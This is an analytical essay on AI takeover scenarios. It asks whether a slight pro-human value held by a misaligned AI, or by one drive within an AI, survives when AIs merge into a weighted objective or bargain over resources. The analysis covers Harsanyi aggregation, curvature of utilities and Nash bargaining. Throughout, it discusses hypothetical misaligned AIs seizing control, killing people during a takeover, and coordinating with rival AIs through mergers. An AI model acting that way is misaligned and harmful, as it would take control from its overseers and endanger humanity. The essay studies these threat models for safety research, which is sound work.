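# How a small pro-human value fares when AI systems, or drives within one AI, bargain over resources

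## Why slight care for humans might matter, and what bargaining adds

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build one, and researchers in AI alignment study how to give such a system goals that match what people want. A misaligned AI is one whose goals don't match. If misaligned AIs seized effective control of the world, which is called an AI takeover, the fate of everyone alive would depend on what those systems valued.

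Many arguments about that outcome assume the AI has no interest in humans at all. In these arguments, the AI expands its industry as fast as it can, and people die as a by-product because it wrecks the climate or takes the Sun's light. But total indifference is a strong assumption. An AI might care about humans very slightly, and keeping them alive might take so few resources that very slight care would be enough.

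An AI's or a group's *pro-human term* is the part of its values that favours the survival or welfare of existing humans. The usual debate is over whether an AI would have one. Much less attention goes to what happens if a real pro-human term has to compete for resources with other values, whether those of rival AIs or of other drives inside the same system. Some ways of settling that conflict would eliminate the pro-human term.

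### The argument over a trillionth

An AI would not spare Earth merely because doing so took little energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy income by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not send strangers $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. An AI that cared about nothing on Earth would get slightly more energy with the gap closed, so it would close it.

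Even a slight care for humans might be enough to stop an AI from killing them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the quantitative case in a comment under Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's own income is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend far more than that on odd purposes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI has similarly odd preferences, one of them may well concern the civilisation that built it. Even a faint preference, for human survival or against it, would outweigh the small gain from using people as raw material.

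Christiano and Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this further in another exchange. Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want, where the weak agents are the ones that happen to exist. (An AI that merely liked happiness could replace people with something happier.) He put humanity's own kindness above one millionth and offered several reasons to expect at least a trillionth from an AI:

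- The only intelligent species anyone has observed has a good deal more than that.
- A mind with a great many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind.
- Selection pressure against so small an expense is close to nil, so training would have little reason to remove it.
- Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind, whereas evolution made no such effort with humans.

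At a billionth, he saw no need for anyone to die. But he still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mostly because of wars between AIs, violence during the takeover and AI preferences that conflict with human survival.

Soares replied that the slight care has to be of the right kind, which is rare. Making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts once the AI is very capable and has reflected on its goals, is in his view "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans. But there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weaker species, and few of them match what its members would want for themselves. The AI would probably prefer some similar use for whatever small share of resources it might set aside for actual people. Soares said, as an example, that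 he might pay $5 to have all the fish get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into something he thought better.

Christiano found this too pessimistic about ordinary helpfulness, because people who try to help someone generally stop when they learn that the person regards the help as murder. Soares shifted slightly, allowing that the argument might support at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random misaligned AI would keep people around and alter them to its taste instead of killing them.

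The core of his position has not changed since. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference about people. They also distinguish an AI with a few humanlike preferences from one that holds the full set of human values at low priority. Only the second can act on all of those values once its other preferences are satisfied, because the first lacks some of them.

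Neither man has much evidence. Christiano is generalising from one species, and Soares is judging the size of a space of possible minds that nobody has surveyed. The narrow-target worry seems a stronger objection to hopes for a flourishing future than to hopes for bare survival, because "don't kill them" is among the simplest things one creature could want for another. Bargaining becomes relevant only if Christiano is at least partly right, since otherwise there is no pro-human value to trade away.

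### What sparing humans would cost

In September 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave numerical estimates on the question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He warned that the notes were low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Nearly all of the *cost of sparing* (the fraction of long-run resources that the AIs give up if humans stay alive) comes from delay. An AI that wants to spread through space must first build up industry, and doing so on Earth at full speed would make the planet unlivable. It could instead expand until it can build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue. The pause loses some resources because the universe is expanding, which puts distant galaxies out of reach of ships that haven't left yet. But this happens over billions of years, so a delay of a month or a year forfeits very little.

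| What the AI preserves | Delay | Fraction of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| Digital copies of people's brains (uploads) | The time needed to round people up and scan them | About a trillionth, possibly less |
| Living people, perhaps in shelters | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Probably well under a billionth |
| Earth's environment | Probably under a year, and under three | Probably under a billionth |

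Supporting humans afterwards would take very few resources. In the reader discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated that eventually giving humans a whole star would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources, at least for a patient AI. People disagree sharply about whether an upload counts as survival.

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction, even though keeping humans alive would take few resources. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would compensate them. He then takes off about 20% for cases where a small motivation exists but isn't enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that slight care is present and sufficient. The odds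 improve somewhat because the AIs might have a large motivation, above one part in a thousand, or might not want rapid expansion. He ends with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The remaining deaths have causes that slight care does little to prevent. AIs might kill many people to take over. If industry has not already caused extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. AIs that actively want people dead add another 4% chance of extinction. He was slightly more pessimistic in the later discussion, where he gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He relied more on outside parties compensating AIs for doing so.

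These probabilities come from multiplying one informed person's guesses, and any of them could be off by a factor of two. The estimates of the resources an AI would give up to spare humans are more reliable, because they rest on how slowly the reachable universe shrinks compared with how quickly an AI could build shelters, but they also depend on an unstated assumption about the AI's patience.

Suppose an AI discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, so that a good thing is worth less to it the later it arrives. Delaying its whole plan by *T* years then reduces the plan's value by the fraction 1 − e^(−rT), which is close to *r* × *T* for short delays. At 5% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a one-month delay loses about 0.4%, or some four million times a billionth. Greenblatt sees danger if a one-month delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million, and a discount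 rate of only 0.0012% a year is enough to reach one in a million. So sparing humans is a small sacrifice only for an AI that values a galaxy gained in the far future almost as much as one gained tomorrow.

Greenblatt's partial answer is that an impatient AI has less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of what it would gain may have lost its value to it by the time it wins. It also has more reason to accept a deal from humans in the meantime. This makes a takeover by an impatient AI less likely but doesn't help people if one happens.

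Slight care can also fail through neglect. Human organisations almost never get around to tiny goals unrelated to their main business, even when those goals would take few resources, and Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AIs would neglect such goals too. Slight care can also fail because of competition.

### Several AIs, or several drives

Christiano's list of ways an AI takeover might end in human extinction begins with conflict between powerful AIs. If all the AIs developed a few days more slowly, they would lose almost nothing, but an AI that slowed down alone might lose much of its share of resources to its rivals. Each AI might therefore destroy humans' habitat even if it mildly preferred that they live, because the first to slow down to spare them could lose out to the others. An agreement to slow down together would fix this, provided the AIs could reach one and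 its terms included sparing humans.

Most of the debate over slight care is nonetheless about one AI with one set of values. This is partly due to a forecast by Soares, who told Christiano that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead fairly easily. It is also because theorists habitually use the simplest model of a rational agent, which has a single ranking of outcomes and so no competing drives to bargain with each other.

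Both assumptions can fail. Several AIs with different values might share control of the world, as the products of different companies or as diverging copies of one system. Or a single AI might contain several drives, none of which runs the whole system. Christiano's definition of kindness allowed for this. To the extent that an agent can be treated as an economy of smaller agents, he asked what fraction of them are kind, "or were kind pre-bargain". That qualifier matters because the fraction that was kind before a bargain is not a measure of how kind the outcome is, and only a kind outcome protects anyone.

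A *faction* is any party to a settlement that has its own values, whether a whole AI, a group of AIs or a drive inside one AI. If bargaining fails, separate AIs can fight or go their own ways. Drives inside one AI share hardware and actions, so it is much less obvious what a breakdown between them would look like. Humans don't need to take part in the bargaining in either case, because the pro-human value belongs to one of the factions.

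### The vocabulary of bargaining

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An AI that assigns 10 to a galaxy full of computers and 10.001 to the same galaxy with humans added would keep the humans, other things being equal.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no faction can gain without another losing. If two AIs each want as many galaxies as they can get, any split that leaves none unused is on the frontier.

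A faction's *fallback*, which game theorists call the disagreement point, is what it gets if the parties fail to agree. If two AIs would then fight, destroy a fifth of everything and come away with 40% each, each has a fallback of 40% and will reject any deal that offers it less. Bargaining protects only the fallback, and Mohseni (2026) stresses in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that this can be worse than what a party had before it met the other side.

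A *linear value* is one for which twice the resources are always twice as good. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is the standard example. A *satiable value* is fully or almost fully satisfied by a limited amount. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* has a homely example: an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which its developers can arrange at almost no expense. For the human payoff, Mohseni uses the formula

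u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where *x* is the share of resources that humans receive and *s* measures how productive those resources are in human hands. With *s* = 1,000, one per cent of everything already delivers more than 99.99% of the possible benefit, and the other 99% adds next to nothing.

### Three meanings of "small"

One of Greenblatt's readers accused him of treating "slight caring" as if it meant giving a "slight percentage of resources". A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys peaches and does not spend 1% of the budget on apples. The reader added that even if preserving Earth takes only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could be an entire galaxy, and an AI might have better uses for it. Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. He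 accepted that an AI which cares purely about the final arrangement of matter would not have this willingness. The two still disagreed about which sort of mind is more natural, but much of their disagreement was about what "slight care" means.

"Small" can describe a value's *weight*, the number that multiplies its utility when someone adds several utilities into one objective. Apples have a small weight and end up with nothing, because the shopper's taste for both fruits is linear. A satiable pro-human term can do well on a small weight. If human survival is worth a millionth as much to an AI as everything else it could have, and costs it a billionth, then the purchase is a bargain a thousand times over. (Weights also depend on the units in which one measures each utility, as Mohseni points out, so a bare figure like 0.001 means little by itself.)

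It can also describe a *resource share*, the fraction of all resources that ends up serving the value. On Greenblatt's figures, a billionth would keep every living person alive, but it would be a near-total defeat for a faction that wanted to fill the galaxies with flourishing people.

It can also describe *bargaining power*. In the asymmetric Nash solution, a standard model of negotiation, the factions choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks, with each gain first raised to an exponent α. This exponent is the faction's bargaining power. Suppose the two AIs that would each salvage 40% from a war have linear values, and one has an α of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Peace saves the 20% that war would have destroyed. The weaker bargainer gets a tenth of that saving and ends up with 42% of the universe.

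Whether a small pro-human value survives bargaining depends on whether it is small because it gets little weight or because its holder has few resources. A dominant AI that gives human survival a weight of one in a billion may find that sparing people isn't quite worth the delay. An AI devoted entirely to humans that controls a billionth of the world's computers would give up everything else it has to save them, but it has almost nothing to offer.

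## Merging several values into one weighted objective

Wars waste resources, and policing a treaty for billions of years would waste some too. Several writers have suggested that powerful AIs with different goals would avoid both by building a single successor that cares about all their goals and handing everything over to it. If one of the original AIs cared about humans, the successor would care about humans to some degree. How much that helps humans depends partly on the weight the successor gives to the pro-human value, and often more on whether that value is satiable or linear.

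### Why AIs might merge instead of trading

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in *trade or merge?* (2008), posted to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Dai begins with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs, but the owners of a bigger company have to keep more managers and staff working for the company's goals instead of their own. Economists call the resulting costs agency costs, and a merged company pays them for as long as it exists.

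In Dai's scheme, two AIs create a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each has to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a *singleton*, a single agent in control of everything. Minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves so that each maximises the common function, with a trusted third party checking the rewriting. But that process might stop when only two groups remain, because no third party is left to check it.

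The better-known version is one step in blogger Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious April Fools' Day essay about God. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. War would be a poor choice for both AIs. Either might lose everything, the winner might be left too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might wreck the universe before its defeat. If both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

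So they make what Alexander calls a *value handshake*. If the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, both AIs rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that turns the universe into "paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix". Alexander thought this better than a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without any trading. It would also present a united front to outsiders.

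Alexander's mix and Dai's weighted average are different, and for some pro-human values the difference decides whether humans get a thousandth of the universe or nothing. If human welfare replaces thumbtacks and a tenth of a per cent replaces 40%, humans seem to end up with a thousandth of the universe, vastly more than they need to survive. This reading looks reassuring for anyone who hopes slight care will save humanity, but it treats the mix and the weighted average as the same thing.

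### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for a weighted average rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, when he was asking how a society should combine its members' interests. Suppose that each party's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so that it always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose that the merged agent's preferences obey the same axioms. And suppose that whenever every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, the merged agent does too, which economists call a Pareto condition. Then the merged agent must maximise

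U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the parties' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describes the merged utility as affine in the individual ones, meaning that it can also include a constant. The constant makes no difference to any choice.

It isn't obvious why these assumptions should lead to addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Count the outcome in which both get coconuts as zero, and let *x* be the value to the group of giving both of them the fruit they want. Now compare two coin tosses:

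- On heads both get the fruit they want, and on tails both get coconuts.
- On heads Ann gets her apple and Bob gets a coconut, and on tails Bob gets his strawberry and Ann gets a coconut.

In both coin tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither of them prefers one toss to the other, so by the Pareto condition the group can't either. The first toss is worth half of *x*. The second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone, so *x* is the sum of those two values. Each value equals that person's utility for the fruit multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the group cares about moving that person from their worst outcome to their best.

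Harsanyi offered the theorem in support of utilitarianism, and Mongin notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to this use. The usual objection is that the theorem's utilities describe choices between gambles and may not measure how well anyone's life is going. AIs that merge to avoid a war can ignore this objection, because they want an efficient deal and don't need to believe it is morally right.

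Doubts about the premises are more relevant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles, and others who reject one of the axioms of expected utility. The proof also assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they don't, a deal that looks good to everyone can make the weights shift as evidence comes in.

Another unstated premise is that the list of parties is fixed. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that pools the preferences of all humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If the population can change, people gain an incentive to create, destroy or modify one another to shift the total in their favour. This would be especially easy for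 AIs. Under a rule that gave every mind equal weight, a faction that copied itself a million times before the merger would far outweigh a pro-human AI that hadn't.

Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the theorem leaves the weights open even if all its premises hold. In the version Treutlein uses, a weight can be zero, so a merged AI could ignore the pro-human term and still satisfy every assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stricter Pareto condition, under which the merged agent must prefer an outcome if one party prefers it and the others are indifferent. This rules out a weight of zero but allows a weight of one in a trillion trillion. A weight that small guarantees only that the merged AI will spare humans when doing so doesn't set back the other factions' goals at all, and it always sets them back somewhat.

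Treutlein does show that agents who want to reach the Pareto frontier must generally all use the same weights. Suppose that two AIs run separate regions of space and both care about paperclips and thumbtacks, but at different exchange rates. The first could make three more paperclips by making one fewer thumbtack, and the second could make one more thumbtack by making two fewer paperclips. If both made the change, the universe would gain a paperclip and lose no thumbtacks. This waste disappears only when the exchange rates match, so an efficient merger can't put a high weight on human welfare near Earth and a low weight on it everywhere else. It can still treat Earth differently, provided that what the pro-human faction wants is on Earth.

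### How a weighted sum divides resources

Let *w* be the weight on the pro-human term, and 1 − *w* the weight on everything else. Suppose for now that both values are linear. The merged AI can then decide about each star or kilogram of rock separately. If a resource adds *h* to the pro-human total when the AI uses it for humans, and *o* to the other total when the AI uses it for something else, humans get it only if

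w × h > (1 − w) × o.

Under this rule, the AI puts each resource to whichever use has the higher weighted value. It makes the same decision about every identical resource, so nothing in the rule leads it to share them between uses.

In Alexander's example, suppose a kilogram of steel can make either a thousand paperclips or a thousand thumbtacks. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the paperclips are worth 600 and the thumbtacks 400, so the merged AI makes paperclips. It does the same with every other kilogram in the universe. The thumbtack AI has given up a 40% chance of winning a war and gets no thumbtacks. A weighted sum of two linear values over the same resources doesn't produce a 60–40 mix, so Alexander's mix must be a division of resources.

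Adjusting the weights can't fix this. If the paperclip weight is above one half, the AI makes only paperclips, and if it is below one half, only thumbtacks. At exactly one half, the AI is indifferent between all possible splits, so it doesn't prefer 60–40 to 99–1.

The merged AI does make both products when resources differ, which is where Alexander expected the efficiency gains. Suppose a tenth of all matter makes twice as many thumbtacks as paperclips, while the rest is equally good for both. The merged AI then makes thumbtacks from that tenth whether the thumbtack weight is 34% or 49%, so the share of matter that goes to thumbtacks still isn't proportional to their weight.

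The AIs could build a successor that always insists on a 60–40 mix, but Harsanyi's theorem implies that both might regret it. Suppose the successor could take a gamble with a 60% chance of turning everything into paperclips and a 40% chance of turning everything into thumbtacks, and that either outcome yields 1% more product because it needs only one kind of factory. The paperclip AI would expect 60.6% of a universe instead of 60%, and the thumbtack AI would expect 40.4% instead of 40%. Both would want the successor to take the gamble, but it would refuse because neither outcome is a mix.

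A discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considered two agents, one that wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 90% turned into staples. Neither gains anything from a smaller amount. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. A merged AI that picks one of the two goals leaves the other agent worse off than a war would have. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, so both do better than they would by fighting. One suggestion was to toss the coin first and then build an AI whose weights depend on the result. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that this technically works but disliked it, because the agents have to choose the outcome themselves and the resulting AI doesn't embody their joint preferences.

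A lottery over weights could be dreadful for humans. A pro-human faction whose utility is linear in resources is indifferent between a guaranteed thousandth of the universe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all of it. The people alive today should prefer the guaranteed share, because they need far less than a thousandth and the lottery would kill them in 999 cases out of 1,000.

### Saving Earth and filling the stars

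The allocation rule has very different results for two kinds of pro-human term, and the difference is easiest to see in a worked example of each.

Suppose first that the term concerns only the humans who already exist. Score it 1 if they survive on Earth and 0 if they die. Score the other factions 1 if they get every resource, and write *c* for the cost of sparing, so that they score 1 − *c* if the merged AI keeps Earth for humans. Keeping Earth gives a weighted total of w + (1 − w)(1 − c), and destroying it gives 1 − w. The AI therefore keeps Earth if

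w > (1 − w) × c.

If the share of value the other factions lose by leaving Earth alone, *c*, is a billionth, as on Greenblatt's figures, the merged AI keeps Earth whenever the pro-human value's weight, *w*, is above about a billionth. This holds even if the other factions want to fill the universe with paperclips. But if they were so impatient that they would lose 0.4% of everything they value from a one-month delay, *w* would have to exceed about 0.4%.

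Now suppose the term is linear in flourishing lives, wherever and whenever they occur. Suppose also that every star could support the same number of such lives, and that the other factions value all stars equally. If we scale both sides' values so that each star is worth 1, the condition becomes w > 1 − w, so any weight below one half gets nothing. A pro-human faction with 49% of the weight would lose every star, including the Sun. The merged AI would have no special reason to spare the people alive now, because under this term they count for no more than people who might have lived around another star.

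The same rule produced both results. Keeping Earth gives the first term everything it values and takes only a billionth of what the other factions could have. That ratio of a billion to one can make up for a tiny weight. For the second term, no star has a ratio better than one to one. Real people who care about humanity probably have values of both sorts. A merged AI would satisfy the first sort with very few resources and drop the second.

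The one-half threshold applies to two parties. With more than two, each resource goes to whichever linear faction gets the most weighted value from it. Only the ranking matters, so a faction with a small weight can win everything if every rival's weight is smaller. For example, if a hundred linear factions valued every star equally, and one had a weight of 1.1% while the others had just under 1% each, that one would take all the stars.

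### What a weight of one in a million means

These thresholds depend on the scales on which the parties measure their utilities. As with temperature, somebody has to choose each scale's zero and unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use coconuts and bananas as the endpoints, but could equally have used other fruit. They also show that one can build the weights into the units, which gives every party a weight of exactly 1.

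For the existing humans, a score of 1 meant survival on Earth. The pro-human faction might instead assign 1 to a galaxy full of happy people and 0.001 to survival on Earth. If the merged AI uses this scale, it keeps Earth only when *w* × 0.001 exceeds roughly a billionth, so *w* must exceed roughly one in a million. If a contract fixed *w* at one in a hundred million but left the scale open, the existing humans would survive under the first scale but not under the second.

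Whoever sets the weights in a merged objective can make a faction's values count for as little as they like. Philosophers worry about utility monsters, imaginary beings who get so much more utility from resources than everyone else that maximizing the simple sum of utilities would mean giving them everything. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* solves this by multiplying the monster's utility by a small coefficient. That works, but doing the same to a pro-human faction would leave it with almost no influence, however strong its preferences.

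One proposal for weighting the parties neutrally is to rescale their utilities until they all vary equally across the possible outcomes. Under some assumptions, this gives every party the same influence over the final choice, but it can still leave a party worse off than if it had refused to merge. In Treutlein's example, two players each choose between two actions, and each ends up with 0 if both do what is best for themselves. Their utilities already vary equally, so no rescaling is needed, and the outcome with the highest total is worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second. Treutlein concludes that the parties should bargain over the outcome directly and work out afterwards which weights correspond to it.

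The scale used to compare the parties' values matters a great deal for humans. If each party's best outcome counted as 1 and its worst as 0, and all parties had equal weights, a faction that wanted only for existing people to survive would get that in almost any merger. But an AI that could win a war outright has no reason to accept those terms.

### Diminishing returns

So far a linear value has taken either all of a resource or none of it. The picture changes if each extra bit of a resource is worth less than the one before. Let *x* be the share of resources that goes to the pro-human term, and suppose that both sides value their shares logarithmically. The merged AI maximises

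w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − x),

and the best choice is x = w. Here at last is Alexander's mix, in which a weight of 60% brings a share of 60%. Getting it requires an AI that feels the loss of half its thumbtacks equally keenly whether it had a million of them or a trillion.

Economists often describe the strength of diminishing returns with a number called curvature, written ρ (rho). When a party's share doubles, the value of the next bit falls by a factor of 2^ρ. At ρ = 0 the value is linear, at ρ = 0.5 utility grows with the square root of the share, and at ρ = 1 it grows with the logarithm. The merged AI keeps moving resources from one use to the other until the next bit has the same weighted value in both, which happens when

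w × x^(−ρ) = (1 − w) × (1 − x)^(−ρ).

Rearranging gives

x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/ρ).

| Curvature ρ | Share for a weight of 40% | Share for a weight of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (almost linear) | 1.7% | About 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 0.5 (square root) | 31% | About 10⁻¹² |
| 1 (logarithm) | 40% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 45% | About 10⁻³ |

A party with 40% of the weight gets a respectable share as long as utilities are at least as curved as a square root, but the share of a party with a millionth of the weight depends almost entirely on the curvature. With square-root utilities (ρ = 1/2), its share is the square of its weight, about a trillionth. On Greenblatt's figures, that might be enough to scan people's brains but probably not to keep their bodies alive. The share rises to a billionth when ρ is about two thirds, and to a thousandth of the universe at ρ = 2.

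Treutlein finds a similar squaring for agents in distant parts of the universe who cooperate without communicating. If the agents have square-root utilities, their gains from cooperating shrink roughly with the square of the probability each assigns to the other's kind of agent. The gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic utilities.

When the pro-human weight *w* is tiny, it hardly matters whether the other factions have diminishing returns. They hold almost all the resources either way, and the last billionth is worth about the same to them whether their returns are linear or diminish gently. If their returns are linear and the pro-human term is logarithmic, the pro-human share is w/(1 − w), or about one in a million when *w* is one in a million. A small pro-human term can therefore still receive resources after a merger with paperclip maximisers if its own returns diminish fast enough.

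If a value's payoff is the logarithm or square root of its resources, the marginal value of resources is infinite at zero, so any positive weight secures it some share. Mohseni's formula for the human payoff, 1 − e^(−sx), has a finite slope of *s* at zero. Against rivals whose payoffs are linear in resources, a pro-human term with weight w therefore gets nothing unless w × s is greater than 1 − w. With *s* = 1,000, a weight of 1% brings a share of about 0.23% and roughly 90% of the possible human benefit, but a weight of 0.05% brings nothing. If a billionth of all resources is enough to satisfy people, *s* is around a billion, and the cut-off falls to a weight of about a billionth, as it did for keeping Earth.

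### Relative and absolute caring

The reader who compared slight care for humans to a shopper's slight taste for apples thought that, contrary to Greenblatt's view, small motivations normally don't suffice. An AI would also need something like diminishing returns on all its other desires, or a strong taste for variety, for small motivations to affect what it does. A shopper who likes variety only a little might buy five favourite fruits and never reach apples, the tenth choice.

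Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither of those things, only an AI that will give up a fixed fraction of its resources. The alternative is an AI that will give up a fixed amount. Suppose that *N* galaxies are within reach and that an AI values human survival as much as *v* galaxies' worth of whatever else it wants. Sparing humans costs it c × N galaxies, so it spares them if

v > c × N.

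If *c* is a billionth and a billion galaxies are within reach, sparing humanity means giving up one galaxy, so an AI that values humanity at half a galaxy will kill everyone. If only a hundred million galaxies were reachable, the same AI would have to give up only a tenth of a galaxy and would spare them. Whether people live depends on the size of the reachable universe when the AI's caring is absolute, as it is here. If its caring were relative, *v* would grow in proportion to *N* and the size of the universe would cancel out.

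Another reader's estimate shows how differently the two kinds of caring treat the same fact. If each person is allotted 8,000 kilograms of matter for body and surroundings, that matter can't be turned into the densest possible computer. By the reader's figures, each second of one person's life would then forgo as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. An AI that counts operations might find this outrageous, but 8,000 kilograms for each of eight billion people is about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass.

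Greenblatt's evidence for relative caring is how people behave. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. The first reader accepted that relative caring describes some human behaviour and suits "parliaments of subagents", but thought it a bad fit for a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Neither Greenblatt nor the reader had experimental evidence.

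The reader is right that nobody can infer a slight share of resources from a slight preference without knowing how the AI's values scale. But the extra assumptions the reader asked for are less unusual than they sound. If an AI's utility is logarithmic in the number of galaxies it has, giving up a small fraction *c* of them lowers its utility by about *c*, however many it has. A fixed desire for human survival then automatically behaves as relative caring. A merger can have the same effect if the contract measures each faction's success as a fraction of the most it could have had, because the loss from sparing Earth then counts for no more in a bigger universe. If the contract counts galaxies one by one instead, that loss grows with every new galaxy that comes within reach.

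The reader also worried about plans with many steps. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random, favouring the options it likes more, and picks "preserve Earth" 10% of the time when asked. If a long expansion gives it six separate occasions to reconsider, and Earth survives only if the AI chooses to preserve it every time, Earth's chance falls to one in a million. A system's quick answers may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do over a long project. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that settles on one plan and sticks to it, because that AI would face the choice only once.

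The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned the assumption that AIs would value resources linearly. Picturing a misaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser means assuming that it always wants more. An AI might instead get 99% of its available utility from very few resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. Carlsmith was writing about whether such an AI would bother to seize power, but the same numbers also affect a merger. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, all the galaxies together add only 0.01 for this AI. Giving up a billionth of them lowers its utility by a hundred-billionth, so the weight needed to save Earth is a hundred times smaller than with a linear AI.

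The effect is larger for a pro-human value that is linear in flourishing lives. Against a fully linear rival, it needed half the weight to get any stars. Against an AI of Carlsmith's kind, it needs only about 1%, and with a weight of 2% it gets almost all of them, while the rival keeps the small stock of resources that provides 99% of what it wants. But this works only if every other faction is as easily satisfied. Carlsmith also notes that the most resource-hungry part of a value system eventually dominates how an AI uses its resources. If another faction wants paperclips without limit and has a weight of 5%, the pro-human value, at 2%, again gets no stars.

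## How fallback and bargaining power set the share

Merging AIs must decide how much weight to give each faction's values. Treutlein advised settling on an outcome first and working out the weights afterwards. That makes the merger a bargain, and its terms depend on what each faction could get without a deal.

In the simplest case, a pro-human faction bargains with everyone else ("the others") over all the resources there are. The resources total 1, and the pro-human faction's share is *x*. Its fallback is d_h, and the others' is d_o. The surplus, 1 − d_h − d_o, is what the two sides save by agreeing. If both want as many resources as possible, any *x* above d_h and below 1 − d_o is better for both than no deal. For years, economists tended to think that theory could not narrow this range and that the exact share depended on a vague "bargaining ability".

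### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a way to pick out a single deal. He assumed two rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's tastes, and he set four conditions on the deal they reach:

- They never choose a deal if another would make both of them better off.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- The units in which someone measures a party's utility make no difference.
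- If some deals that they weren't going to choose become unavailable, they still choose the same deal as before.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

The proof starts by choosing units in which the product-maximising deal gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the product-maximising deal could have a product above 1, the maximum. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set of deals whose gains also add up to at most 2. In that larger set, by the first two conditions, the parties choose the deal that gives each of them 1. That deal is also in the available set, so by the last condition they choose it there too.

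In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a merged agent that gave both men's utilities equal weight would have left it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, for a product of only 56. If someone multiplied all of Jack's numbers by a thousand, the merged agent would give him everything, but the Nash bargain would stay the same. The choice of units for a faction's utility can reduce its influence in a weighted sum but not in a Nash bargain.

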